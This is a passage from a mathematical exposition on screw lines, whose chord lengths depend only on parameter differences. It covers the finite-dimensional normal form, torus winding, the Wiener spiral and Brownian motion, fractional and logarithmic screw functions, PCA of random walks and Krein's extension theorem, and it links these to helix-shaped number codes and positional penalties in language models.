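x(t) = (A₁ cos k₁t, A₁ sin k₁t, …, Aₘ cos kₘt, Aₘ sin kₘt, ct),

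with positive radii A₁, …, Aₘ, distinct positive angular frequencies k₁, …, kₘ, and a drift speed c that may be zero. The squared chord is

F(t)² = 2A₁²(1 − cos k₁t) + … + 2Aₘ²(1 − cos kₘt) + c²t².

If the spectral measure has finitely many masses, the integral formula reduces to this sum. Since F determines a screw line up to a rigid motion, the curve must be the one above. Conversely, if the curve lies in d dimensions, the rotations Uₛ turn in at most d/2 perpendicular planes. So there are at most d/2 frequencies, and the motions along the remaining directions add up to a single straight drift.

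The screw lines of the Gaussian and exponential kernels do not fit in any finite-dimensional space, because their frequencies fill a continuum. A finite-dimensional code can at best approximate them over a limited range.

### Counting dimensions

The normal form has 2m coordinates without a drift and 2m + 1 with one. To show that the curve needs all of them, Seixas and Barbosa (2020), in *On Curves and Tubes in ℝⁿ*, look at its derivatives. Any flat that contains the curve must also contain the directions x′(0), x″(0), x‴(0) and so on. For two circles, the first four derivatives form a 4 × 4 matrix with determinant

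A₁²A₂² · k₁³k₂³ · (k₁² − k₂²)².

The determinant for m circles follows the same pattern, with a factor Aⱼ²kⱼ³ for each circle and a factor (kᵢ² − kⱼ²)² for each pair. A drift adds one row and one column, which multiplies it by c and by every kⱼ². None of these factors is zero when the frequencies are distinct, so the derivatives are linearly independent and the count is exact.

The factors kᵢ² − kⱼ² also show why the frequencies must be distinct. The curve (3 cos t, 3 sin t, 4 cos t, 4 sin t) combines circular motions in two perpendicular planes, but its third and fourth coordinates are always 4/3 times its first and second, so it is a circle of radius 5 in a single plane. In the spectral measure, the masses 9 and 16 are at the same frequency and add up to 25.

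A screw line that spans an odd number of dimensions always has a drift, so it never closes or stays in a bounded region. In three-dimensional space, the only bounded screw lines are circles and single points. The seam of a tennis ball, a closed curve that does not lie in a plane, is therefore not a screw line at any speed of travel. The dimension of a curve here is the dimension of the smallest flat containing it, which need not pass through the origin. The circle (cos t, sin t, 5) counts as two-dimensional although its vectors span three dimensions, so one should subtract the mean from a code before counting its dimensions.

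Tingley proves that a screw arc in Euclidean space, however short, extends to the whole line in exactly one way, and that the extension stays in the flat that the arc spans. The arc determines the small motions that slide one part of it onto another, and repeating these gives the large ones. Uniqueness can fail in infinitely many dimensions. For example, F(t)² = |t| and F(t)² = min(|t|, 1) both belong to screw lines, and they agree up to t = 1 but differ after that. Even in finite dimensions, the extension relies on exact distances. On a short, noisy arc, slow motion around a circle looks like drift along a straight line.

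### Two frequencies and a drift in five dimensions

Take

x(t) = (2 cos t, 2 sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, t).

The curve's squared chord is F(t)² = 8(1 − cos t) + 2(1 − cos 2t) + t². The squared speeds of the three motions are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, so the curve has speed 3.

| t | Slow circle, 8(1 − cos t) | Fast circle, 2(1 − cos 2t) | Drift, t² | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 8 | 4 | 2.47 | 3.80 |
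| π | 16 | 0 | 9.87 | 5.09 |
| 3π/2 | 8 | 4 | 22.21 | 5.85 |
| 2π | 0 | 0 | 39.48 | 6.28 |

We can check the first row using two pairs of points on the curve. The difference from x(0) = (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) to x(π/2) = (0, 2, −1, 0, π/2) is (−2, 2, −2, 0, π/2). The difference from x(π) to x(3π/2) is (2, −2, −2, 0, π/2). Both differences have squared length 12 + π²/4.

A plot of this curve's first three principal components could easily mislead. Over ten turns of the slow circle, the drift has a variance of about 329, the slow circle 4 and the fast circle 1. The first three components therefore account for 99.7% of the variance and show something very close to the ordinary helix (2 cos t, 2 sin t, t). But the chord for t = π/2 is 3.24 on that helix and 3.80 on the full curve. The fast circle has only 0.3% of the variance but can still matter a good deal for short distances, because nearly all the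 variance comes from the drift over the full range.

### Closed curves and curves that wind round a torus

Without a drift, a finite-dimensional screw line closes exactly when all its frequencies are whole multiples of some base frequency, which need not be one of them. With frequencies 2 and 3, the two circles repeat every π and 2π/3, and the whole curve repeats every 2π, the period of the base frequency 1.

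Chakrabarti, Sahay and Williams (2017), in *Curves of Constant Curvature and Torsion in the 3-Sphere*, study unit-speed curves on the unit sphere in four dimensions that combine two circular motions, with radii A₁ and A₂ and frequencies k₁ and k₂. The squared radii add up to 1, and so do the squared speeds A₁²k₁² and A₂²k₂². A weighted average of k₁² and k₂² is therefore 1, so one frequency is below 1 and the other is above it. One of their examples has frequencies ¼ and 5/3. Both are multiples of 1/12, so the curve closes after 24π, when the slow circle has made 3 turns and the fast one 20. Their other example has frequencies ½ and √29/2, whose ratio is irrational, so the curve never closes.

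The two angles k₁t and k₂t determine each point on such a curve. Each angle is a point on a circle, so the pair is a point on a torus, or equivalently a square with opposite sides glued together. On this square, the curve is a straight line that re-enters at the opposite edge each time it leaves. If k₁/k₂ is rational, the line eventually returns to its starting point; otherwise, it passes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus.

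The curve (cos t, sin t, cos √2t, sin √2t) nearly returns to its starting point at t = 24π, when the first circle has completed 12 turns and the second has made 12√2 ≈ 16.971. The second circle is 0.029 of a turn, or 0.185 radians, short of its starting point, so F(24π) = 2 sin(0.0925) ≈ 0.185. The longest chords on this curve are close to 2√2 ≈ 2.83. At t = 24π + 0.087, the error is split between the two circles and the gap falls to 0.107.

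| Turns of the first circle | Turns of the second circle | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.071 | 0.443 |
| 12 | 16.971 | 0.185 |
| 29 | 41.012 | 0.077 |
| 70 | 98.995 | 0.032 |

The gap at these successive best returns is roughly 2.2 divided by the number of turns. It never reaches zero because √2 is irrational.

Near-returns of this kind are unavoidable. Recording the position of the second circle at the start and after each of the first N turns of the first circle gives N + 1 positions. If the second circle is divided into N equal arcs, two of these positions must share an arc. The number of turns between them is at most N, and that many turns from the start bring the second circle back to within 1/N of a turn. The same argument works for m circles, but the return may take up to N^(m−1) turns. For a return to within a tenth of a turn on every circle, the bound is 10 turns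 with two frequencies and 100,000 with six.

So every bounded screw line in finitely many dimensions comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point. The same is true of every other point on the curve, because the curve can slide along itself. The Gaussian kernel's screw line is also bounded but never comes back. A code that uses a few circles to keep distant values apart can only postpone the near-repetition until after the largest value it has to represent.

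Three or more frequencies allow intermediate cases. For the frequencies 1, √2 and 1 + √2, the third angle is always the sum of the other two. The curve does not close, but it fills only a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional torus of possible angles.

### Constant speed and constant curvatures

Suppose instead that we are given only the path of a curve, without its parameter, and want to know whether it can be parametrized as a screw line. The speed must be constant, so the parameter must be proportional to arc length. The remaining condition is on the curvatures.

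A smooth curve in n dimensions has n − 1 curvatures. Applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure to the curve's successive derivatives gives a frame of perpendicular unit vectors at each point, the first of which is the tangent. The first curvature is the rate, per unit of length, at which the tangent turns towards the second frame vector. The second curvature is the rate at which the second vector turns towards the third, and so on. A circle of radius r has a single curvature, 1/r, and both curvatures of the helix (cos t, sin t, t) are ½.

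On a screw line all the curvatures are constant, because the rigid motions that slide the curve along itself preserve them. The converse uses the fundamental theorem of curves, that two curves with the same speed and curvatures are congruent. Seixas and Barbosa prove this for curves of any speed. If x has constant speed and curvatures, the shifted curve t ↦ x(t + s) has the same speed and curvatures. So some rigid motion carries x(t) to x(t + s) for every t, and the distance between two points on the curve depends only on the difference between their parameters.

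Monterde (2004), in *Curves with Constant Curvature Ratios*, derives the same curves by solving the equations of the moving frame. When the curvatures are constant, these are linear equations with a constant matrix, whose only nonzero entries are the curvatures just above the diagonal and their negatives just below it. Its eigenvalues are all different because none of the curvatures is zero. They are imaginary and come in pairs ±iω, and each pair gives one circular motion. In odd dimensions one eigenvalue is unpaired and must be zero, which produces the drift.

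For the five-dimensional example above, the four curvatures are about 0.497, 0.362, 0.369 and 0.205. Their squares add up to 5/9. Multiplying this sum by the squared speed, 9, gives 5, which equals the sum of the squared frequencies, 1² + 2². For every finite-dimensional screw line, the squared speed times the sum of the squared curvatures equals the sum of the squared frequencies.

The unevenly traversed circle (cos t³, sin t³) passes the test because its curvature is 1 everywhere, and using t³ as the parameter makes it a screw line. No change of parameter makes the ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) a screw line, because its curvature is 2 at the ends of the long axis and ¼ at the ends of the short one.

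A curve whose curvatures stay in constant proportion need not be a screw line. By Lancret's theorem, the two curvatures of a curve in three dimensions have a constant ratio exactly when the tangent makes a constant angle with some fixed direction. A thread wound at a steady slope around an oval column has this property. Monterde gives an example on the unit sphere, with first curvature 1/√(1 − a²s²) at distance s along the curve and second curvature a times as large, for a constant a. It climbs at a constant slope, as a helix does, but its curvatures increase towards its ends.

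Geometers, including Chen (2006), call curves with constant curvatures W-curves. (Felix Klein and Sophus Lie introduced the name in 1871 for a wider class that includes logarithmic spirals.) Chen also gives a test that doesn't use curvatures: a curve is a W-curve exactly when every chord meets it at the same angle at both ends. Differentiating the squared distance ‖x(t) − x(s)‖² shows why. Its derivative is 2⟨x(t) − x(s), x′(t)⟩ in t and −2⟨x(t) − x(s), x′(s)⟩ in s. The distance depends only on t − s exactly when these derivatives sum to zero, which means that the chord has the same inner product with both tangents. At constant speed, equal inner products mean equal angles.

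### Screw lines and their linear images

The ellipse (2 cos t, sin t) consists of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. It is the image of the unit circle under a linear map that doubles horizontal distances. Its squared chord from s to t is

4 sin²((t − s)/2) · (1 + 3 sin²((s + t)/2)),

and the second factor depends on where the chord is. The chord from t = 0 to t = π/2 has length √5 ≈ 2.24, while the one from π/4 to 3π/4 has length 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

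More generally, let x(t) be a sum of terms Aⱼ cos kⱼt + Bⱼ sin kⱼt, where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are now vectors and the frequencies are distinct. Chakrabarti and colleagues call such a curve in four dimensions a Lissajous curve. It is a screw line exactly when Aⱼ and Bⱼ have equal lengths and are perpendicular for each j, and the planes they span for different frequencies are perpendicular to one another. If there is a drift, it must be perpendicular to all the planes. These conditions are sufficient because they describe the normal form, up to the starting angle on each circle. They are also necessary because a curve can be written in terms of sines and cosines in only one way, so a screw line's coefficient vectors must be those of the normal form.

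Perfect circles still fail to form a screw line when their planes are not perpendicular. The curve (cos t, sin t + cos 2t, sin 2t) adds two unit circles whose planes share the second axis. Its chord is √2 from t = 0 to π/2 but √10 from t = π to 3π/2. Adding a drift within the plane of a circle also fails to give a screw line. The cycloid (t − sin t, 1 − cos t), the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, has a chord of 3.72 from t = 0 to π but 5.14 from t = π/2 to 3π/2.

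Nor does it help to require constant speed. Geometers say that a closed curve is of finite type if its coordinates are finite sums of sines and cosines of arc length, a notion that Petrović–Torgašev (2002), in *3-Type Curves in the Euclidean Space E5*, traces to Chen's work around 1980. One such curve is

(2 sin³ t, 2 cos³ t − 3 cos t, 3 sin t),

which contains only the frequencies 1 and 3 and has constant speed 3. It cannot be a screw line, because it is closed and spans three dimensions. Its chord from 0 to π/2 is √14 ≈ 3.74, and from π/4 to 3π/4 it is 2.83.

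The difference matters when researchers regress activations on sines and cosines, as they do when fitting helices to number representations. Regressing the points of the ellipse on cos t and sin t gives a perfect fit (R² = 1). A good fit shows that the code is close to a linear image of a screw line, but not that equal differences in value correspond to equal distances. A linear image may be enough for the rest of the network, because if the linear map is invertible, any linear function of the points on the circle is also a linear function of the corresponding points on the ellipse.

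Plots are not a reliable test either. Plotting the first coordinate of (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) against the third gives an arc of the parabola y = 2x² − 1, although the curve in four dimensions is a screw line. The regression coefficients can be used for a proper test because they estimate the vectors Aⱼ and Bⱼ. For the ellipse, these vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular but unequal in length, so the ellipse is not a screw line.

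## The Wiener spiral and its fractional relatives

The Wiener spiral is the screw line with F(t)² = |t|, so points whose parameters differ by 4 are only twice as far apart as points whose parameters differ by 1. Its frequencies fill a continuum, so it does not fit in any finite-dimensional space, but it is easy to write down.

### Indicator functions of growing intervals

Take the Hilbert space of square-integrable functions on the real line. For t ≥ 0, let x(t) be the indicator function of [0, t]. For t < 0, let x(t) be minus the indicator function of [t, 0]. If s < t, then x(t) − x(s) is the indicator function of the interval from s to t. The squared norm of this function is t − s, so F(t)² = |t|.

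If two intervals do not overlap, the product of their indicator functions is zero except perhaps at a shared endpoint, so the chords over those intervals are orthogonal. Any three points on the curve therefore form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the middle point, as Kahane (2007) points out in *A Brownian quasi-helix in R^4, built from an automatic sequence*. The points x(0), x(1), x(2) and x(3) are corners of a cube, and the path through them in order follows three perpendicular edges. With n + 1 equally spaced points, the path follows n edges of an n-dimensional cube.

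Every stretch of the curve is infinitely long. If we divide the unit stretch into n equal parts, each chord has length 1/√n, so the n chords have total length √n, which grows without bound.

The curve also has no tangent anywhere. A tangent at x(t) would be the limit of the directions of the chords from x(t) to x(t + h) as h shrinks. The chords over [t, t + h] and [t, t + h/100] have inner product h/100 and lengths √h and √h/10, so the angle between them has cosine 1/10 and is about 84°. This angle is the same for every h, so the directions do not converge.

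The spectral measure is as simple as it could be. Substituting v = tu for t > 0 gives

∫ sin²(tu)/u² du = t ∫ sin²(v)/v² dv = πt/2,

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The curve with F(t)² = |t| therefore has dγ(u) = (2/π) du. Equal ranges of frequency contribute equal amounts of squared speed, which engineers know as the flat spectrum of white noise. The total squared speed is infinite, in keeping with the infinite length. The squared radii have density 1/(2πu²), whose integral diverges at low frequencies, so the spiral leaves every ball although it has no drift.

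A ball of radius ε centred on the curve covers a parameter interval of length 2ε², so covering the unit stretch takes 1/(2ε²) balls, rounded up, as Dospolova, Germanskov and Zaporozhets (2026) note in *Regularity of Gaussian processes, metric entropy and the Wills functional*. For ε = 0.1 that is 50 balls, and halving the radius multiplies the number by four, as it would for a piece of flat surface. In this sense the spiral has dimension 2, although the flat that contains it has infinitely many dimensions. Kahane states that the spiral's Hausdorff dimension is 2 and that the corresponding "area" of any stretch is the length of its parameter interval.

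### Wilson, Kolmogorov and Halmos

In a 1935 paper that Tingley cites as the origin of metric transformations, W. A. Wilson showed that the real line with the distance √|t − s| embeds in Hilbert space. Kolmogorov named the resulting curve the Wiener spiral in a 1940 note, after Norbert Wiener, who had built the mathematical model of Brownian motion.

Paul Halmos set the curve as a problem in a 1967 textbook on Hilbert space, asking for a continuous curve whose chords over non-overlapping intervals are always orthogonal. He called it a crinkled arc because it seems to make a right-angled turn at every point, and remarked that every attempt at a construction led to essentially the same answer. Vitale (1975), in *Representation of a crinkled arc*, credits Gordon Johnson with proving in 1970 that all crinkled arcs are equivalent.

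Pythagoras' theorem shows why. Let y be a crinkled arc that starts at the origin and never stands still, and let φ(t) = ‖y(t)‖². The chord from y(s) to y(t) is orthogonal to the chord from the origin to y(s), so

φ(t) = φ(s) + ‖y(t) − y(s)‖².

So φ increases continuously, and we can use it as a new parameter. The squared distance between two points is then the difference between their parameters. This is the screw function F of the Wiener spiral, and screw lines with the same F are congruent, so the curve is congruent to the Wiener spiral.

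Vitale used this uniqueness to write every crinkled arc on the unit interval, after the same adjustments, as

x(t) = √2 Σ eₙ sin((n − ½)πt) / ((n − ½)π),

where n runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and e₁, e₂, e₃, … are perpendicular unit vectors. Each coordinate is a smooth sine wave, but the amplitudes fall off only as 1/n, too slowly for the sum to have a derivative.

### Brownian motion as a curve of random variables

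Brownian motion is a random function B with B(0) = 0 whose increments over non-overlapping intervals are independent, where B(t) − B(s) is normally distributed with mean zero and variance |t − s|. Kolmogorov viewed a random process as a curve of random variables. Each B(t) is then a single point, whereas the more usual approach fixes the random outcome and treats B as a jagged function of time. The distance between B(s) and B(t) is the square root of the variance of their difference, √|t − s|. The curve t ↦ B(t) is therefore the Wiener spiral, and the orthogonality of its chords over non-overlapping intervals corresponds to the independence of the increments.

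Kahane describes the reverse construction, which produces Brownian motion from the spiral. It uses a length-preserving linear map from square-integrable functions to normal random variables with mean zero. The images of the indicator functions have the variances and covariances of Brownian motion. The map sends perpendicular unit vectors to independent standard normal variables, so replacing each eₙ in Vitale's series with such a variable gives a formula for B(t) on the unit interval. Proving that B is continuous takes a further step, because convergence in Hilbert space controls only averages over all outcomes.

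The spiral is much more regular than any outcome of B. Every chord of the spiral over a parameter step of 0.0001 has length exactly 0.01. Dospolova and colleagues quote a theorem of Paul Lévy that the largest change in B over a time step h anywhere in the unit interval is close to √(2h log(1/h)) when h is small, which is about 0.043 for h = 0.0001.

### Random walks in growing dimension

Two independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A random walk in such a space therefore takes steps that are almost orthogonal to one another, like the edges of the cube above. Kabluchko and Marynych (2022), in *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I*, turned this observation into a theorem. They consider a walk of n independent steps with the same distribution in d dimensions, divide all its positions by √n, and let n and d both go to infinity. They assume the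 following:

- A step has mean zero, and its squared length has mean 1.
- Different coordinates of a step are uncorrelated.
- The squared step lengths are uniformly integrable, which means that very long steps account for a negligible part of the mean squared length, whatever the dimension.
- The largest variance of any single coordinate goes to zero as d grows.

Under these conditions, the set of points the walk visits converges in probability to the unit stretch of the Wiener spiral in the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. This distance compares two shapes by placing them as close together as possible in a common space and measuring the greatest distance from a point of either one to the other. Kabluchko and Marynych prove that two sets in a Hilbert space are close in this distance exactly when a suitable rigid motion brings them close in the ordinary sense.

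The limit is not random. In a fixed dimension, a long rescaled walk looks like Brownian motion and comes out differently each time. When the dimension grows too, almost every walk has nearly the same shape. To see why, let S be the position after n steps X₁, …, Xₙ. Then

‖S‖²/n = (‖X₁‖² + … + ‖Xₙ‖²)/n + (1/n) Σ ⟨Xᵢ, Xⱼ⟩,

where the last sum is over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. By the law of large numbers, the first term is close to 1. The second has mean zero, and if v₁, …, v_d are the variances of the coordinates, its variance is 2(1 − 1/n)(v₁² + … + v_d²). The vₐ add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most the largest of them, which goes to zero by the last condition. If the d coordinates have equal variances, the second term has a standard deviation of about √(2/d), which is 0.14 in 100 dimensions and 0.014 in 10,000. The same calculation applies to the part of the walk between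 any two steps, and inequalities for the maximum of a random process extend the estimate to all pairs at once.

The last condition is essential because if one coordinate kept half the variance however large d became, the walk would still follow a random one-dimensional Brownian path in that coordinate. The other conditions allow steps with independent coordinates, steps in a uniformly random direction, or steps of one unit forwards or backwards along a randomly chosen axis. The theorem does not require d to exceed n. When n is far larger than d, a walker that moves along the axes must use each one many times, but its forward and backward steps on each axis largely cancel.

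Convex hulls converge as well. The closed convex hull of the unit stretch consists of all non-increasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], because averages of the indicator functions of intervals [0, t] are non-increasing step functions. This hull is far larger than the curve, since the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it grows exponentially in 1/ε, a result Dospolova and colleagues recall from the theory of monotone functions.

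Jin, Marynych and Molchanov (2026), in *Set-indexed and multiple sums in high dimensions*, extend the theorem from sums of the first k steps to sums over other sets of steps. In one version, the steps lie on an m-dimensional grid, with m fixed, and each sum covers a rectangular block with one corner at the origin. After division by the square root of the number of steps, the sums converge to the indicator functions of such blocks in the unit cube. The squared distance between two blocks is the volume that belongs to exactly one of them. For the rectangles [0, ½] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, ½], that volume is ½ and the distance is 0.71. If one side of the rectangle stays fixed while the other grows, the limit is an ordinary Wiener spiral, reduced in size. The surface as a whole is not translation-invariant, because adding ½ to both side lengths of a rectangle increases its area by ¼ if both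 start at 0 and by ¾ if both start at ½.

In the other version, each step carries an independent random label with distribution μ, and one adds up the steps whose labels lie in a set A. The squared distance between the limits for two sets A and B is the probability that a label lies in exactly one of them. Jin and colleagues restrict the family of permitted sets to a Vapnik–Chervonenkis class, which means that there is an upper limit on the size of a finite set from which the family can pick out every subset. The intervals [0, t] satisfy this, since they cannot pick out the larger of two positive numbers without the smaller. Jin and colleagues also impose the technical condition that countably many sets in the family approximate all the others.

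### Powers of the parameter difference

Other powers of |t| also give screw lines. Let F(t)² = |t|^(2H) with 0 < H < 1, so that F(t) = |t|^H. The substitution v = tu, for t > 0, gives

∫ sin²(tu) u^(−1−2H) du = t^(2H) ∫ sin²(v) v^(−1−2H) dv.

Call the last integral C. Near v = 0 its integrand behaves like v^(1−2H), which has a finite integral exactly when H < 1. For large v, convergence requires H > 0. Within this range, F is the screw function of a curve with

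dγ(u) = u^(1−2H)/C du.

For H = ½, the density is constant and gives the Wiener spiral. Increasing H shifts weight from high frequencies to low ones.

These are the "other interesting curves" in the title of Kolmogorov's 1940 note. The corresponding Gaussian process is fractional Brownian motion, which Benoit Mandelbrot and John Van Ness named in 1968. Its increments over a time t have variance |t|^(2H). *Hadamard fractional Brownian motion* (2025) notes that fractional Brownian motion is a helix in Kahane's geometrical sense. Some of its variants are only quasi-helices, on which the length of the chord between times s and t depends on its position but stays within constant factors of a function of |t − s|.

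The exponent determines how sharply the curve turns. The chords from x(0) to x(1) and from x(1) to x(2) both have length 1, and their inner product is ½(2^(2H) − 2).

| H | Density of γ proportional to | Angle between successive unit steps | F(100) | Hausdorff dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | √u | 107° | 3.2 | 4 |
| ½ | constant | 90° | 10 | 2 |
| ¾ | 1/√u | 66° | 31.6 | 4/3 |
| 1 | point mass at u = 0 | 0° | 100 | 1 |

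For H > ½, each step tends to point in the same direction as earlier ones, and this tendency fades slowly. Two unit steps that start n units apart have an inner product of about H(2H − 1)n^(2H−2), which is about 0.04 for H = ¾ and n = 100. For H < ½, the inner products are negative, so the curve repeatedly doubles back. As H approaches 0, the angle between consecutive steps approaches 120° and all distances approach 1, as in a regular simplex. All these curves with H < 1 have infinite length, because dividing a unit interval into n equal parts gives n chords of length n^(−H), and their total length, n^(1−H), grows without bound.

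At H = 1 the screw function is |t|, which only the straight line has. As H rises towards 1, C grows without bound. The weight on any range of frequencies from a > 0 to b shrinks to zero, and the weight between 0 and a tends to 1. The spectral measure therefore converges to a point mass at zero, which corresponds to a drift at unit speed.

For H > 1, no metric space contains a curve x with distance |s − t|^H between x(s) and x(t) for all real s and t. The distance from x(0) to x(2) would be 2^H, which is more than 2, but x(1) is at distance 1 from both, so this would violate the triangle inequality.

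Under the correspondence with infinitely divisible laws, this family corresponds to the symmetric stable laws, which have characteristic functions exp(−|t|^(2H)). A sum of independent copies of a random variable with such a law has the same distribution as a single copy, up to scale. The Wiener spiral corresponds to the Cauchy distribution.

### Logarithmic screw functions

Chords can also grow far more slowly than any positive power of t. Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022), in *KERPLE*, derive functions that grow this slowly to penalize attention between distant tokens in a language model. They start from a known rule for making new squared distances from old ones. If F is a screw function, then so are F^α, for 0 < α < 1, and √(log(1 + F²)).

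The rule follows from two integrals over λ from 0 to infinity,

log(1 + y) = ∫ (1 − e^(−λy)) e^(−λ)/λ dλ

y^α = c ∫ (1 − e^(−λy)) λ^(−1−α) dλ,

where c is a positive constant that depends on α. Put y = F(t)². Each integral then adds up, with positive weights, the squared chords 2(1 − exp(−λF(t)²)) of the spherical screw lines that Schoenberg's criterion provides, so the result is again the squared chord of a screw line.

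The power rule turns the straight line into the fractional curves with H = α. The logarithmic rule turns the Wiener spiral into a curve with F(t)² = log(1 + |t|). This curve has nearly the same chords as the Wiener spiral for small t, so it is just as rough, but its chords grow much more slowly at long range. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the chord of the Wiener spiral grows from 10 to 100, and that of the logarithmic curve from 2.1 to 3.0. The logarithmic curve still eventually leaves every ball, because its chord length tends to infinity.

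The straight line itself yields F(t)² = log(1 + t²), whose spectrum has a simple form. Because

log(1 + t²) = ∫ 2(1 − cos ωt) e^(−ω)/ω dω,

the squared radii have density e^(−ω)/ω and the squared speeds have density ωe^(−ω). The squared speeds add up to 1, so this curve has a finite speed. The squared radii have an infinite sum because of the slowest circles, which is what makes the curve unbounded. Its kernel exp(−F(t)²) is the Cauchy kernel 1/(1 + t²).

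More generally, Chi and colleagues list log(1 + a|t|^p) for a > 0 and 0 < p ≤ 2. No larger p is possible, because F(t)/t would then tend to zero as t → 0, so the curve would have zero speed and be constant.

### How many dimensions a unit stretch takes up

No finite-dimensional space can contain even a short arc of the Wiener spiral exactly. But the arc can look almost flat in a principal component analysis, because most of its variance lies in a few directions.

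To find the components on the unit interval, subtract the mean of the curve from every point. The average squared distance from the mean is half the average of |t − s| over all pairs, which is 1/6. The k-th component is a half-cosine. Apart from sign, the coordinate of x(t) along it is

(√2/(kπ)) cos(kπt),

so the first component makes half an oscillation over the interval, the second a whole one, and so on. To check this, take the function g(t) = −½ ∫ |t − s| cos(kπs) ds, with s running from 0 to 1. Once the mean is subtracted from g, this is what the inner products of the centred curve produce when applied to the cosine. Differentiating twice gives g″(t) = −cos(kπt), and g′(0) = 0 because the cosine has mean zero. So g is cos(kπt)/(kπ)² plus a constant, which the subtraction removes. The variance along the k-th component is therefore 1/(π²k²). Dividing by 1/6 gives its share of the total,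 (6/π²)/k².

The first component holds 61% of the variance and the first six hold 91%. It takes twelve to reach 95% and 61 to reach 99%. These shares do not depend on the length of the stretch, because multiplying the parameter by a constant only rescales the curve. If one measures from the starting point instead of the mean, the components are the sine waves in Vitale's series, and the first holds 81%.

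Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, obtained the same shares for random walks with many steps in very many dimensions. (Both give 80% for the first two components together, but the formula gives 76%.) With m equally spaced points, Moore and Ahmed's eigenvalues lead to a share of

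3 / ((m² − 1)(1 − cos(πk/m))).

For ten points the first component has 62%, already close to the limit.

A smooth curve concentrates its variance much more strongly. The table compares the spiral with the screw line of the Gaussian kernel exp(−t²/2), also over a unit stretch.

| Component | Wiener spiral | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.07% |
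| 4 | 3.8% | less than 0.002% |

Over a short interval, a few terms of a Taylor series describe the Gaussian curve almost perfectly, and each additional component has to come from a higher power of t. A longer stretch of the curve spreads over more components. The Wiener spiral has no derivatives, and the share of its kth component falls only as 1/k². For the fractional curves, the share eventually falls as 1/k^(1+2H), which is faster for larger H.

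Plots of the leading components hide the roughness of the spiral. The first two components, proportional to cos πt and cos 2πt, trace an arc of a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions and found close matches to the predicted curves for various pairs of components. The length of the interval sets the frequencies of these cosines, so doubling the length would halve the frequencies. They are not frequencies of the spiral itself, whose spectrum is flat.

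Earlier researchers had mapped the evolution of H3N2 influenza in two dimensions and found that extra dimensions did not improve the map's predictions. Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions, analyzed it as if it were the virus data, and found the same thing. They concluded that the real data were unlikely to have come from a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions.

As a remedy, they propose computing the components on the first half of a walk and measuring the variance along them in the second half. In their 100-dimensional simulation, this largely removed the dominance of the first component. On an exact Wiener spiral, the components from the first half would capture none of the variance in the second, because every chord in one half is orthogonal to every chord in the other. On a finite-dimensional screw line, they would capture all of it, because any arc spans the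 whole space.

As in the five-dimensional example, the missing components matter most at short distances. The first twelve components of the unit stretch of the spiral hold 95% of the variance. Yet for two points whose parameters differ by 0.01, the true distance is 0.1, while the distance in the projection onto these components is typically about 0.035. Reproducing chords over a step h requires a number of components on the order of 1/h.

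Another kind of approximation keeps the relative error bounded at every scale. Patrice Assouad constructed curves in three or more dimensions on which ‖x(t) − x(s)‖ always lies between two fixed positive multiples of √|t − s|. Kahane showed that both multiples can be close to 1 if the dimension is large enough, and then studied an explicit curve in four dimensions. At each integer step, this curve moves one unit along one of four perpendicular axes, taken in rotation, and a fixed pattern of signs determines whether it moves forwards or backwards. Multiplying the parameter by 16 enlarges the curve by a factor of exactly four, as it does on the Wiener spiral. However, four dimensions are too few to approximate the spiral's distances closely. After 17 steps the curve is 5 units from its start, compared with 4.12 on the spiral, and its points for t = 22 and t = 42 are 2 units apart, compared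 with 4.47 on the spiral.

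## What a finite run of integers reveals about frequency and dimension

A learned code has one vector for each integer from 1 to n, while the normal form for finite-dimensional screw lines describes curves defined for every real t. The number of dimensions the n points span, which is at most n − 1, determines how much of such a curve they fix. If the distances between the points are exactly translation-invariant and the points span fewer than n − 1 dimensions, they fix every frequency and radius, up to an ambiguity that comes from sampling at integers. If they span all n − 1 dimensions, they are compatible with any frequency.

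### Krein's extension theorem

Krein's extension theorem states that every screw arc, which is defined only on a finite interval, is part of a full screw line. Suzuki adds that Krein and Langer described all possible continuations of a given arc.

A finite run of points at the integers can be extended to all the integers without adding a dimension. Suppose that the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ is F(|i − j|) for all i and j from 1 to n. Then x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ have the same distances among themselves as x₂, …, xₙ, so some rigid motion T carries each xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁. Define xₙ₊₁ as T(xₙ). Its distance from xᵢ₊₁ equals the distance from xₙ to xᵢ, as invariance requires, and its distance from x₁ defines F(n). Repeating this step extends the run forward, and using the inverse of T extends it backward.

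*The Positive-Definite Completion Problem* (2023) uses a similar idea for continuous kernels. A theorem on Toeplitz matrices extends the kernel from |t| < a to |t| < 2a, and repeating the step extends it to the whole line. Jorgensen and Niedzialomski (2012), in *Extension of Positive Definite Functions*, prove the theorem with operators and note that their argument also works for squared distances. The argument fails in the plane, where Walter Rudin found a kernel on a square that cannot be extended.

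Jorgensen and Niedzialomski also point out that a kernel has either one continuation or infinitely many, and the same is true of arcs. If the screw lines x and y both continue an arc, √p·x and √(1 − p)·y can be combined in perpendicular spaces for any p between 0 and 1. The squared chords of the combined curve are weighted averages of those of x and y, so it continues the arc too.

### Three continuations of one arc

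For the arc with parameters from 0 to 1 and F(t)² = 2|t| for |t| ≤ 1, one continuation is the Wiener spiral scaled by √2, which keeps F(t)² = 2|t| for all t.

A second continuation has F(t)² = 2 min(|t|, 1). It lies on the unit sphere, and its inner products are max(0, 1 − |t|), so points whose parameters differ by more than 1 are perpendicular.

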